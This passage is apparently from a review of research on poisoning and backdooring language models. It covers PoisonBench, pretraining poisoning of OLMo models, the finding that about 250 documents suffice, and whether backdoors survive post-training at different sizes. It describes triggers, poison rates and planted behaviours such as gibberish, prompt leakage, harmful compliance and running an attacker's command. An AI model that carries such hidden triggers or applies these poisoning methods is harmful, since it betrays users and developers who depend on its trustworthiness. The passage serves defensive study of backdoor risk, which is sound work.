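In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) covered a much wider range of model sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They trained 22 models with SFT on unpoisoned data, then with DPO on preference data in which they had altered a small share of the examples. They tested two kinds of attack, both of which used a trigger.

In content injection, the trigger makes the model mention a particular company, politician or political topic. Fu and colleagues poisoned 3% of the data and measured how much more often the model mentioned the target with the trigger than a model given the same training on clean data. This is the right baseline for a backdoor, and the difference corresponds to (ASR before − b) in the retained share. In alignment deterioration, the trigger makes the answers worse in one respect, such as helpfulness or honesty.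 They poisoned 5% of the data and used an existing reward model to grade the answers. The score is how far the grade falls below that of a cleanly trained model.

Each figure in the table is an average over four targets for content injection or four qualities for alignment deterioration. The table includes the model series for which Fu and colleagues list more than one size.

| Series | Sizes | Content injection | Alignment deterioration |
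|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B | 8.0, 29.2, 15.7, 31.0, 78.3, 54.0 | 16.3, 23.3, 27.4, 27.6, 30.9, 33.5 |
| Qwen 1.5 | 4B, 14B | 36.8, 81.9 | 24.5, 28.7 |
| OLMo | 1B, 7B | 9.7, 15.0 | 13.1, 17.3 |
| Gemma 2 | 2B, 9B | 10.6, 8.9 | 20.1, 24.9 |
| Yi 1.5 | 6B, 9B | 2.3, 0.7 | 24.1, 26.9 |
| Llama 2 | 7B, 13B | 66.9, 12.0 | 20.2, 24.0 |

Fu and colleagues call the effect of size mixed. For content injection, the largest model was easier to poison than the smallest in three of these series and harder in the other three. In Llama 2, the score fell from 67 to 12 as the model nearly doubled in size.

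The alignment deterioration column is much more regular. The score rises with size in all six series, and in Qwen 2.5 it rises at each of the five steps. Fu and colleagues do not make this point, and their conclusion about size comes from content injection. The increases are small, about three to five points in each series with two sizes. Some of that may be an artefact, because if larger models also give better answers to begin with, their answers have more room to get worse. Still, the pattern agrees with the positive slopes Bowen and colleagues found, and it extends to Gemma 2, which showed the opposite trend in their experiments.

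The trend for content injection is scattered, while the other attack's is steady, and this seems to be because content injection is very sensitive to details other than size. With the trigger present, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 mentioned Tesla in about 4 more answers out of 100, and Starbucks in about 95 more. Fu and colleagues suspect that the difference depends on how often a clean model already mentions the target. When they repeated the Tesla test on Llama 3 8B with eight different triggers, the result ranged from 5 to 97.

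They also found that the log frequency of mentions rises roughly linearly with the poison rate. For Tesla in Llama 3 8B, the fitted slope implies each extra percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency by about four. On a curve that steep, a small difference in how readily two models learn will look large at any single poison rate. Fu and colleagues compared sizes at one rate and with one trigger, so a jump such as the one from 31 to 78 between the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen 2.5 could reflect a modest difference in susceptibility. Comparing how many poisoned samples each size needs to reach the same ASR would be less fragile.

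Fu and colleagues trained two models with the current year, as stated in the prompt, as the trigger, then tested years that had not appeared in training. Both models behaved normally for earlier years and gave unhelpful answers for years later than those in the poisoned data. The larger model, Qwen 1.5 14B, lost more helpfulness than Llama 3 8B, but Llama 3 8B lost more truthfulness. The models also come from different developers, so size may not explain these differences. Souly and colleagues cite Hubinger and colleagues, and Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, as other work on triggers that refer to events after a model's release. Such triggers matter for persistence because a model has to learn a rule about time, not just a reaction to a fixed phrase.

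PoisonBench applied clean SFT first and poisoned DPO last, so its scores measure the backdoors before any later clean training could weaken them. Developers who pretrain on web text worry about the reverse order, in which the poisoning comes first.

### Whether faster learning implies longer keeping

Bowen and colleagues combine their result with that of Hubinger and colleagues to warn that backdoors may become easier to insert and harder to remove as models grow. For real backdoors, the evidence for easier insertion is the Code Backdoor slope, which was not statistically significant, with some support from PoisonBench. The evidence for harder removal comes only from Hubinger and colleagues, because Bowen and colleagues stopped after five epochs in which the poisoned examples were always present.

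Susceptibility is easier to measure than persistence, but whether it can serve as a proxy depends on why larger models learn the planted behaviour faster. Bowen and colleagues offer two possible explanations.

One possible explanation is that larger models need fewer examples to learn anything, including clean data. A model that picks up a planted rule from 50 poisoned samples may adapt just as quickly to a clean dataset. This could either overwrite the backdoor sooner or leave it alone, depending on whether the backdoor and the clean data rely on the same weights. Very large models may also need smaller weight changes to learn the clean data, as Luo and colleagues speculated. Learning more efficiently could therefore make a backdoor last longer or fade faster.

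The second explanation is that fine-tuning strips safety training from larger models more easily. This would account for the Harmful QA result even if larger models have no special ability to learn from poison, but it would also count against the warning. Safety training and backdoors are both behaviours that a model learned earlier and that later training can wear away. If larger models lose safety training faster, the strongest of the three slopes would be a reason to expect them to lose backdoors sooner too. Bowen and colleagues propose testing this explanation by checking whether size matters more when models learn harmful behaviour than when they learn something harmless. If it matters equally for both, safety training is probably not the cause.

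## October 2024: five model sizes poisoned during pretraining

Bowen et al., Fu et al. and Hubinger et al. all poisoned models that had already finished pretraining. In October 2024, Zhang et al. instead poisoned the pretraining data and then applied clean SFT and DPO, the sequence that worries developers who train on web text. They present this as the first test of its kind. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, and planted four behaviours. Three still had a measurable effect after post-training, and one of these appeared to grow stronger with model size.

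Zhang and colleagues presented the work at the ICLR machine learning conference in April 2025. The conference version reports the same experiments but explains two of the results differently, and one of those changes matters a lot for persistence.

### One dataset for five sizes

The models are versions of OLMo, a decoder-only model with public training code and data. OLMo already came in sizes of 1 and 7 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues built versions with 604 million, 2 billion and 4 billion parameters by changing the number and width of the layers.

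Every model trained on 100 billion tokens from Dolma, OLMo's pretraining collection, which is about 5% of the total. Pretraining is expensive, and a shorter run let the researchers try more combinations of size and behaviour. Poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the tokens and were placed at random positions, so they kept appearing until the end of pretraining. Post-training was therefore the only stage without poisoned data.

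Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker could realistically poison 0.1% of the pretraining data. Wikipedia supplies 4.3% of OLMo's pretraining data, and an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia, which is nearly 0.3% of the whole dataset.

For SFT, they used OpenAssistant, a public set of assistant conversations, and the preferred answers in HH-RLHF, a public set of human judgements about helpfulness and safety. They filtered unsafe answers out of the HH-RLHF set with Llama Guard 2, Meta's safety classifier. They then ran DPO on the same two datasets.

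They planned to publish 105 model checkpoints, covering seven poisoning setups, five sizes and three stages of training. Since 7 × 5 × 3 = 105, there seems to have been only one pretraining run for each combination of setup and size, so a small difference between two sizes could be chance.

### Four behaviours and how they were scored

| Planted behaviour | Trigger | Score | What a clean model received for comparison |
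|---|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Share of answers with a perplexity above 100 | The same triggered prompts |
| Leaking the prompt | Yes | Largest share of the prompt repeated in any of ten answers | A hand-written request designed to extract the prompt |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | Share of answers that Llama Guard 2 classifies as unsafe | The same triggered requests |
| Altered beliefs | No | Share of comparisons in which the attacker's preferred answer has the higher probability | The same questions |

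Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. For a text of n tokens to which the model assigns probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ ln pᵢ)

Zhang and colleagues calculated each answer's perplexity with Llama 3 8B and counted any answer above 100 as gibberish. A perplexity of 100 means the tokens have a typical probability of 1%.

Their leakage score is the length of the longest series of tokens that appears in the same order in the prompt and the answer, with gaps allowed, divided by the length of the prompt. If 40 tokens of a 50-token prompt reappear in order, the score is 80%. They took the highest score from ten answers, reasonably assuming that an attacker can ask more than once. Like the 32 attempts that Hu and colleagues allow, this makes an occasional behaviour look more reliable than it is.

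The comparison for leakage is also unusual. A clean model hasn't been trained to respond to the trigger, so the researchers instead gave it a request that earlier work had designed to extract prompts. This is a sensible way to test whether poisoning helps an attacker, but it doesn't measure the baseline b in the retained share, which requires the same triggered input for both models.

For altered beliefs, Zhang and colleagues wrote 50 comparisons between products and 50 between facts, such as which of two mountains is taller. The poisoned documents always favoured one product, chosen at random, or the wrong fact. The researchers wrote 50 questions about each comparison, using 40 to poison the data and 10 for testing, which gives 500 test questions each for products and facts. Altered beliefs have no trigger and affect every user who asks about the topic, so they are not a backdoor in the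 sense used here, but they are still a useful test of how much planted material survives post-training.

### Gibberish persisted at every size

With 0.1% poison, the models wrote gibberish in response to up to 100% of triggered prompts, both after SFT and after DPO. Without the trigger, their answers had the same perplexity as those of clean models, so a developer running ordinary tests would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor.

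This is strong evidence that a pretraining backdoor can survive post-training. We can learn little about the effect of model size from it, because scores near 100% leave no room for one size to score higher than another. Kandpal et al. had the opposite problem in 2023, because fine-tuning removed their backdoors completely.

Zhang and colleagues also pretrained all five sizes with less poison, which moves the scores away from the ceiling. Each step cut the amount tenfold:

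| Poison rate | Poisoned tokens out of 100 billion | Gibberish after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 million | On up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| 0.01% | 10 million | Similar to 0.1% at all five sizes |
| 0.001% | 1 million | Still clearly present |
| 0.0001% | 100,000 | Below the rate at which the effect becomes clear |

The threshold therefore lies between 100,000 and 1 million poisoned tokens. Souly and colleagues later found that 420,000 tokens were sufficient, which is within this range, although they used different gibberish and a different score.

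Differences between sizes should be easiest to see near the threshold, where some models might keep the backdoor and others lose it. Zhang and colleagues report no pattern there clearly explained by size. But the poisoning rates they tested were far apart. If a 7B model needed half as much poison as a 604M model to end up with the same backdoor, both thresholds could easily fall between the same two rates.

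### Prompt leakage grew with size

In the 604M model, the backdoor extracted slightly less of the prompt than the hand-written request did from a clean model. In the larger models, it extracted more, and the gap widened as the attacker sampled more answers.

This is the only behaviour for which Zhang and colleagues found an effect of model size, and they changed their account of it between the two versions. In the October 2024 version, their heading was that more capable models are more vulnerable to poisoning, and they suggested that larger models pick up malicious patterns more readily during pretraining. In the conference version, they narrowed the heading to say that successful prompt extraction requires large models, and suggested that larger models are more vulnerable because they follow instructions better.

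The earlier explanation is about susceptibility and the later one is about skill, so neither involves larger models forgetting less. A model that is bad at following instructions will also be bad at repeating a long prompt accurately, however well it has learned the trigger. Models acquire much of that skill in post-training, so a larger model could leak more after clean training than before it, much as ASR rose during SFT in Hu and colleagues' experiments.

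### Altered beliefs survived, with no clear trend

Poisoned models favoured the attacker's answer more often than clean models did, for both products and facts, after SFT and after DPO. The increases were much smaller than the effect on gibberish, and none exceeded 25 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues do not report a pattern with model size.

This shift is harder to interpret than gibberish because clean models already prefer one of the two products. If the attacker chose that product, the poison has nothing to change. Zhang and colleagues account for this by reporting the increase over a clean model, (ASR after − b), which is the numerator of the retained share. They do not report the same increase before post-training, so the denominator is missing.

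### Why the models did not comply with harmful requests

The fourth behaviour did not measurably persist. When harmful requests contained the trigger, poisoned models gave unsafe answers about as often as clean models did. This appears to contradict the findings of Hubinger and colleagues, whose backdoors mostly survived safety training.

In the October 2024 version, Zhang and colleagues attributed the result to ordinary safety fine-tuning, which they said had overwritten the backdoor, and contrasted this with the sleeper agents result. If that were right, it would be evidence that clean training removes backdoors from models of up to 7 billion parameters. It would also fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that models forgot biased answers faster when the later training opposed them directly. Of the four behaviours, HH-RLHF most directly opposes compliance with harmful requests.

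The conference version withdraws this explanation and says SFT and DPO were not the reason, because at 0.1% poison the models could not reliably produce the behaviour "even before any safety training". Complying with a harmful request requires a coherent answer, which is much harder to write than gibberish or copied text. The poison did have some effect. With the trigger present, the poisoned models often produced rambling text, and a sample from the 7B model was already incoherent before post-training.

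The revised explanation is more plausible but has little published support. Zhang and colleagues give sample outputs from before post-training but no attack success rates for that stage. Their models were clearly weak. The 7B model averaged 51% on eight standard benchmarks, compared with 63% for the fully trained OLMo 7B and 56% for the fully trained OLMo 1B.

If the backdoor was never there, the experiment can't measure its persistence. The retained share would be meaningless because its denominator, (ASR before − b), would be close to zero. The disagreement with Hubinger and colleagues then mostly disappears, because they fine-tuned a working backdoor into their models before safety training began. Zhang and colleagues question whether a real attacker would get that access, but their objection is to the scenario and doesn't affect the measurement of persistence.

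Zhang and colleagues suggest that a more capable model with enough poisoned data might learn the behaviour, and that the behaviour may need a higher poison rate than the others. Both suggestions are about susceptibility, and they make the negative result less reassuring for a developer with a larger model. A 7B model that has seen a twentieth of its normal training data could fail to learn a complicated backdoor that a fully trained 70B model learns easily.

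Both versions report the same benchmark scores, the same poison rates and the same main finding, that three of the four behaviours persist. But Zhang and colleagues had not updated the public preprint by January 2026, so it still contained the claim that safety training overwrote the backdoor.

### The same poison, but different training lengths

Because every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, the poison count and the poison rate were identical at all five sizes. At 0.1%, each model saw 100 million poisoned tokens. This looks like a clean comparison of model size, but the amount of training per parameter changed by a factor of nearly twelve:

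| Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Multiple of the Chinchilla ratio (20) | Average on eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 604M | 166 | 8.3 | 47% |
| 1B | 100 | 5.0 | 49% |
| 2B | 50 | 2.5 | 50% |
| 4B | 25 | 1.25 | 50% |
| 7B | 14 | 0.7 | 51% |

Zhang and colleagues describe the dataset as roughly following the Chinchilla rule, which is fair for the two largest models. The smallest model trained on more than eight times the recommended amount of data, and the largest on less than three quarters of it. Souly and colleagues make the same point.

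One consequence appears in the last column, where the 7B model scored only four points higher than the 604M model despite having almost twelve times as many parameters. The 1B and 7B models were two points apart, while the fully trained OLMo models of those sizes are seven points apart. Since the models in this set hardly differed in capability, they were a weak test of whether larger models keep backdoors longer because they are more capable.

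It is unclear which way the uneven training would push the results. The small models had far more training relative to their size, which might have fixed the planted behaviour more firmly. The large models had more spare capacity but had not learned to use it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that incomplete training may explain why they saw no clear pattern for three of the four behaviours. They conclude that "the impact of model scale on vulnerability to poisoning attacks remains an open question", and ask for more experiments.

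A different design would not have removed the problem. If P is the number of poisoned tokens, r the poison rate, k the number of training tokens per parameter and N the number of parameters, then

P = r × k × N

When model size grows, the amount of poison, the poisoning rate or the number of training tokens per parameter must also change. Zhang and colleagues fixed the amount of poison and the poisoning rate, so larger models got fewer training tokens per parameter. If they had instead trained every model at the Chinchilla ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter with 0.1% poison, the 604M model would have seen about 12 million poisoned tokens and the 7B model 140 million. A larger effect in the 7B model could then have come from the extra poison. Souly and colleagues fixed the amount of poison and the number of tokens per parameter, so the poisoning rate fell as models grew. A difference between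 model sizes therefore can't be attributed to size alone.

### No score from before post-training

The larger obstacle to measuring persistence is that Zhang and colleagues scored the behaviours only after SFT and after DPO. They published just a few sample outputs from the models as they were straight after pretraining. The 7B model, for instance, repeated a 50-token prompt exactly and recommended the printer brand favoured in the poisoned data. These samples show that the largest model had learned both behaviours, but not how often it produced them or whether the smaller models had learned them equally well.

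Without those rates, nobody can calculate the retained share. Based on the published scores, the 604M model's weak result on prompt leakage could mean that it never learned to repeat prompts, or that it learned to and then lost the ability during post-training.

The pretrained models were hard to score because they had trouble with conversations and because the chat formats in the poisoned documents differ from the one Zhang and colleagues used in post-training. Scores taken in the poison's format before SFT and in OLMo's format afterwards would differ for reasons other than forgetting. Gibberish is an exception because a model can produce it without holding a conversation, which is why Souly and colleagues chose it to follow a backdoor throughout pretraining. If the checkpoints from before post-training are available, other researchers could obtain some of the missing scores without pretraining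 the models again.

The belief test is another exception, since it compares the probabilities of two fixed answers and the model doesn't have to write anything. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller version of it before and after SFT. They pretrained five models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter. The poison favoured one company over a competitor, in three pairs of companies taken from Zhang and colleagues. Before SFT, the poison had roughly the same effect at every size, especially at the higher poison rates. After identical SFT, the 65M model retained about 40% of the effect and the 709M model less than 15%.

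In this test, the larger models lost a larger share of what the poison had taught them, even though they saw more of it. Graf and colleagues held r and k fixed, so the poison count grew with model size, and the 1.3B model saw twenty times as many poisoned tokens as the 65M model. The models started from similar levels, so the larger ones did not simply have more to lose.

Each of their experiments used only 20 test questions, so one changed answer moves the score by five percentage points. Their largest models are only about the size of the smallest that Zhang and colleagues tested, and they did not run DPO. The planted belief also has no trigger. Company names appear in ordinary text, but a trigger normally does not, so clean training may weaken a belief about two companies faster than it weakens a backdoor.

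## October 2025: the number of poisoned documents needed from 600 million to 13 billion parameters

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues tested fixed numbers of poisoned documents in models of different sizes. Unlike the models of Zhang and colleagues, these all trained on about the same number of tokens per parameter. The team came from the UK government's AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

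The October 2025 study found that, at every size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor and 100 were too few. This result shows how easily the models could be backdoored, not how long the backdoor lasts, because the models had no later clean training.

### Seventy-two models

Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, which made eight combinations of model size and data size. With three poison counts and three random seeds for each combination, they trained 72 models in total.

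The planted behaviour was the gibberish output that Zhang and colleagues had used, which researchers can measure during pretraining. They can't yet measure a backdoor for complying with harmful requests at that stage, because a pretrained model continues whatever text it receives, harmful or not. That backdoor shows up only after safety training has taught the model to refuse harmful requests that lack the trigger, so testing it would have meant finishing pretraining and fine-tuning every model first.

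### How they measured gibberish

The researchers took 300 excerpts of ordinary text that the models had not trained on and had each model continue them, once with the trigger added and once without. They then compared the average perplexity of the two sets of continuations. A large gap means the trigger is making the model write nonsense. They counted a gap of more than 50 as a successful attack because they judged that the text is noticeably degraded by then.

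Subtracting the untriggered score matters when comparing sizes, because small models write less predictable text even without a trigger. In the charts in Anthropic's summary of the study, the untriggered perplexity was roughly 25 to 50 for the 600M model and under about 30 for the 7B and 13B models.

The gap is an average over prompts, not an ASR. An increase of 240 could mean that the trigger mildly garbled every continuation, or that it turned 40% of them into text with an increase of 600 and left the rest unchanged. An increase of 480 does not mean that the backdoor works twice as often as at 240. Comparing when models of different sizes cross the threshold is more informative.

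### The results at each size

No model learned the backdoor from 100 poisoned documents, but all of them learned it from 250, with an average increase in perplexity above 200 at the end of training at every model size. The table shows the calculations for 250 documents, which contain about 420,000 tokens. Its last two columns are approximate readings from Anthropic's charts, converted from percentage of training completed to number of poisoned documents seen.

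| Parameters | Training tokens | Poison rate | Tokens per poisoned document | Documents seen when the effect appeared | Perplexity increase late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600M | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 48 million | about 190 | about 240 |
| 2B | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 160 million | about 110 | 410–520 |
| 7B | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 560 million | 140–150 | 400–500 |
| 13B | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1.04 billion | 140–150 | 400–500 |

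The smallest model learned the backdoor last and most weakly. The 2B model learned it first, so the order does not follow size.

With 500 documents, the differences mostly disappeared. The increase stayed near zero for all four sizes until the models had trained on about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, then rose steeply for all of them together. It ended between about 355 and 460, slightly higher for the two smaller models than for the two larger ones.

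These results contradict the older assumption that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the training data. Under that assumption, if the 600M model needed 250 documents, the 13B model would have needed about 5,400.

The experiment tested only three counts of poisoned documents, so it shows only that the number a model needs lies somewhere between 100 and 250 at every size. One model could need two and a half times as many as another without changing any of the pass or fail results. Suppose the number needed grows as N^γ, where N is the number of parameters. A factor of at most 2.5 over a 22-fold range of sizes means that γ lies between about −0.3 and 0.3. A model a hundred times larger than the largest one tested could then need anywhere from a quarter as many documents to four times as many. The timing of the rise in attack success narrows this range somewhat, though only by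 eye, and "near-constant" is the right description for the sizes tested.

### The same model with more clean data

In the main experiment, larger models were trained on more data, so Souly and colleagues also ran several tests in which they changed only the amount or arrangement of the data.

The simplest comparison used 600M and 2B models trained on half the normal amount of text, the normal amount, or double. The backdoor appeared after about 150 to 250 poisoned documents in the 600M model and about 100 to 200 in the 2B model, regardless of the amount of clean text.

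They tested a different behaviour on Pythia 6.9B, a public model whose developers also released checkpoints saved during pretraining. They resumed training from a checkpoint halfway through, adding poisoned samples that taught the model to switch from English to German after the trigger. This is a more targeted change than gibberish, because the output has to remain coherent. Over 300 training steps, they varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. Runs trained on the same number of poisoned samples had similar ASRs, even though the runs with lower poison rates had trained on far more clean text by that point.

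They also inserted the same poison at three points in Pythia's pretraining, after about 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 steps. The model learned the backdoor equally well each time, after about four batches made up entirely of poisoned samples, even though it had trained on four times as much clean text by the last point as by the first.

The language-switching backdoor was also fairly precise. The poisoned Pythia did not switch language without the trigger, although it sometimes responded to a similar phrase. Its scores on eight standard benchmarks were within about a percentage point of the original model's.

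However, the Pythia runs show that the number stays constant only when the poison is mixed in the same way. When more of each batch was poisoned, the model needed more poisoned samples in total. Each batch produces one update to the weights, and Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of updates that contain poison, so putting many poisoned samples in one batch would waste most of them. Pythia's batches held 1,024 samples, so the four fully poisoned batches contained about 4,100, far more than the 250 documents that were enough when spread across a training run. The team expects such concentrated poisoning to be rare in real attacks, where a few documents are scattered through a huge dataset.

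### Fine-tuning with 1,000 to 100,000 clean samples

The same pattern held when the poisoning happened during SFT. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already refuses harmful requests, to comply with them when the trigger was present. They mixed various numbers of poisoned samples into between 1,000 and 100,000 harmless ones, and ran each combination five times. ASR depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned samples. The models still refused harmful requests that did not contain the trigger.

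They repeated the test on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo through the company's public fine-tuning service. For the language-switching behaviour, ASR passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned samples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples. The learning rate had a much larger effect than dataset size. With a dataset of 1,000, cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned samples needed from 20 to 90. In comparisons of models across studies, the effect of different learning rates can easily be larger than the difference between the models.

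GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned samples than Llama did before it complied with harmful requests. Size is one possible reason, but OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning service, which may use LoRA or a different learning rate. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the effect of size.

One result does not fit the rule that only the number of poisoned samples matters. When all the poison came at the end of Llama's fine-tuning, the model needed more poisoned samples after training on 10,000 harmless samples than after training on 1,000. Souly and colleagues say they have no good explanation, but suggest that the earlier training may move the weights to a region where the planted behaviour is harder to learn. The effect did not appear when the poison was spread evenly through the data.

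### The log log trend

Souly and colleagues also looked for equations that describe how ASR depends on the number of poisoned samples p and the dataset size n. They used symbolic regression, in which a program tries many combinations of simple mathematical operations and keeps the simplest one that fits well. For language switching in GPT-3.5-turbo, it produced

ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^p)

Taking logarithms gives ln(1/ASR) = 0.9^p · ln(n/2). Solving for the number of poisoned samples then gives

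p = ln[ln(n/2) / ln(1/ASR)] / ln(1/0.9)

The dataset size appears inside two logarithms, hence the "log log n" in summaries of the study, so the number of poisoned samples needed grows extremely slowly as the dataset grows. To reach an ASR of 80%, the equation gives about 32 poisoned samples for a dataset of 1,000 and 37 for a dataset of 100,000, so the attacker needs about five more samples for a hundred times more data. The Llama equation has almost the same form and gives an increase of between three and four samples.

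Both figures for GPT-3.5-turbo are below the 50 to 90 samples that the experiment needed. Rounding may explain this, because the published constant has only one digit. A value of 0.94 instead of 0.9 would give about 54 and 63. Either way, the equation is more useful for showing the shape of the trend than for forecasting how many samples an attacker needs.

The researchers warn that many other functions would fit the same points about as well, and that a small change to the data or the allowed operations can produce a different equation. One of their selection rules favoured equations containing n, so the presence of n in the two fine-tuning equations is weak evidence that dataset size matters. With no poison, the GPT-3.5-turbo equation gives an ASR of 2/n, or 0.2% for 1,000 samples and 0.002% for 100,000. Nobody would expect an unpoisoned model to switch to German less often because its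 dataset was larger, and no experiment of this size could detect the difference.

The equation for Pythia's pretraining has no n in it:

ASR = 0.0047^(0.37^p)

It gives an ASR of about 90% at p = 4, which matches the experiments only if p counts fully poisoned batches. So the log-log trend comes only from fine-tuning, with each fit based on a single model. None of the three equations contains the number of parameters, so the trend cannot be used to predict how many poisoned samples a larger model would need.

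### Whether larger models offset the dilution

The number of poisoned documents needed could stay constant for two reasons. The amount of clean data and the number of parameters might not matter, or extra clean data might make the poison less effective while extra parameters help the model learn from it faster, so that the two effects roughly cancel. In the second case, larger models would be more susceptible, as Bowen and colleagues concluded from fine-tuning.

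Souly and colleagues lean towards the second explanation but state it conditionally. If additional clean data weakens poisoning even slightly, then models that train on more of it and still learn the backdoor from 250 documents must be more susceptible. Their tests show little sign of that weakening. The number of poisoned samples needed barely changed when the amount of clean data varied fourfold in the 600M and 2B models and a hundredfold in fine-tuning. If dilution has no effect, the constant count implies that the number of parameters has no effect either, and the result no longer agrees with that of Bowen and colleagues.

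Two of the settings allow a more direct comparison because the models saw nearly the same amount of text and the same numbers of poisoned documents. The 600M model with double data trained on 24 billion tokens, and the 2B model with half data trained on 20 billion. The smaller model learned the backdoor after about 150 to 250 poisoned documents and the larger after about 100 to 200. This suggests that larger models may be more susceptible, but the ranges overlap and the models differ in size by only a factor of about three.

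Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Homeopathic Learning* that dilution does not always have the effect this argument assumes. They fine-tuned models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on a fixed set of poisoned examples and added more and more clean ones. In one experiment the poisoned examples were lists of numbers, written by a copy of the model that had been told to answer everything in German. The lists contain no German, yet a model trained on them can pick up the habit. Trained on only 5,000 of these lists, Qwen3-8B never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 similar lists from an ordinary copy of the model, Qwen3-8B answered in German to 72% of prompts that contained the trigger and to none of the others.

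Repeating the 5,000 poisoned lists for just as many steps had no effect, so the extra training steps were not the cause. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean examples provide a contrast. When every example contains both the task and the trigger, the data don't show which one goes with the planted behaviour, and training tends to attach the behaviour to the task. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger show that the behaviour depends on the trigger.

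In another experiment, with Gemma-3-4b, 600 poisoned examples among about 20,000 clean ones produced the planted behaviour in 77% of triggered answers, but 100 poisoned examples in a dataset of the same total size produced it in under 8%. This is consistent with a minimum count of poisoned examples. However, the same 5,000 lists gave 0% or 72% depending on what surrounded them, which is evidence against the idea that the count alone determines the result.

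The number lists are an unusually indirect kind of poison, whereas the poisoned documents in the pretraining experiments show the planted behaviour openly. Still, the finding may help explain why the Llama results were so stable. For every poisoned sample, Souly and colleagues included a harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal, so the amount of contrast grew with the amount of poison. The data they varied a hundredfold was unrelated harmless text. Clarke and colleagues did not compare model sizes, so their results do not show whether larger models need less contrast.

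### Gibberish and harder behaviours

Gibberish is probably among the easiest behaviours to plant, because the model does not have to understand the request or write a coherent answer, and any departure from normal text counts towards success. Anthropic says the two main unknowns are whether the pattern continues in larger models and whether it holds for more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code or ignoring safety training. Earlier studies had found those behaviours harder to plant. Zhang and colleagues could not reliably plant compliance with harmful requests even with 100 million poisoned tokens, about 240 times as many as the 250 documents contain.

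*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) raises the same objection in assessing an attack on AI agents. It argues that the 250-document result makes poisoning of the data supply more plausible, but does not show that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex policy for stealing data. It also points out that the largest model tested is much smaller than the leading systems, many of which are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the network. The pretraining experiments used only ordinary dense models.

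In October 2026, Hu and colleagues tested a harder behaviour, running an attacker's command when the trigger appeared, in models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Most of their experiments used a fixed poison rate of 0.1%, but a few used a fixed number of poisoned documents. With 250 documents, the backdoor was absent from the finished models in all five runs, which covered all three sizes and two kinds of trigger. The table shows the runs with one of those triggers, a rare string. Each figure is the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts produced the command after all post-training.

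| Poisoned documents | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | not tested |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | not tested | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

At 50,000 documents, the result varies with model size but does not rise with it. The jump at 1.7B may be mostly chance, since each cell is a single run. In the main experiments, the 1.7B model was trained on about ten times as many poisoned documents but scored lower, averaging 4.0% across three seeds that ranged from 0.3% to 9.4%.

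These runs do not refute the 250-document result, because their poisoned documents were much shorter. At about 200 tokens each, 250 of them contain about 50,000 tokens, while 250 of the longer documents contain 420,000. The row with 2,500 short documents comes closest to that token count, and there the backdoor was barely detectable. Souly and colleagues drew all their documents from the same range of lengths, so it is unclear whether a model needs a minimum number of documents, a minimum number of tokens or both.

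The more serious problem is that Hu and colleagues do not report a success rate before post-training for the runs with 250 documents. Those models may never have learned the behaviour, or they may have learned it and then lost it. A success rate of zero at the end of training is compatible with either, but only the second would give a developer reason to hope that post-training can clean up a poisoned model.

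No published experiment appears to have repeated the 250-document test above 13 billion parameters. GPT-3.5-turbo may well be larger than that, but OpenAI has not disclosed its size, and its backdoors came from fine-tuning. The claim that poisoning becomes easier as models grow therefore depends on extrapolation. Souly and colleagues argue that a larger dataset gives an attacker more places to insert text while the number of documents needed stays nearly the same. The first point is hard to dispute. Anthropic cautions against reading too much into the second, because attackers were already limited mainly by whether they could get particular text into a training set, and less by how many documents they must write.

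### Why a constant count does not measure persistence

None of the 72 models went through SFT or preference training. The poisoned documents were spread throughout pretraining, so there was almost no clean training between the last of them and the final measurement. The experiments therefore give something like the "before" figure for the retained share, but no "after" figure. Souly and colleagues state that they did not demonstrate an end-to-end attack.

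The pretraining runs do contain a little clean training between poisoned documents. The average gap was 48 million tokens for the 600M model and about a billion for the 13B model. The 13B model must have kept something across those gaps, because a model that forgot everything it had learned from one poisoned document before it saw the next could not have built up a backdoor from 250 of them.

This is at most a hint, because the curves show the combined result of what each document added and what each gap removed. A large model that learned a lot from each document and lost a lot in each gap could look much like a small model that did less of both. The gaps also contained more of the same kind of web text, whereas post-training uses a different kind of data, usually at a different learning rate, and sometimes trains directly against the planted behaviour.

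The gibberish backdoors of Zhang and colleagues survived SFT and DPO, but that does not show whether a backdoor planted with 250 documents would. Those documents contain 420,000 tokens, which is between an amount of poison that left a clear effect in Zhang and colleagues' models and one that did not. Zhang and colleagues' poisoned documents also had a different format.

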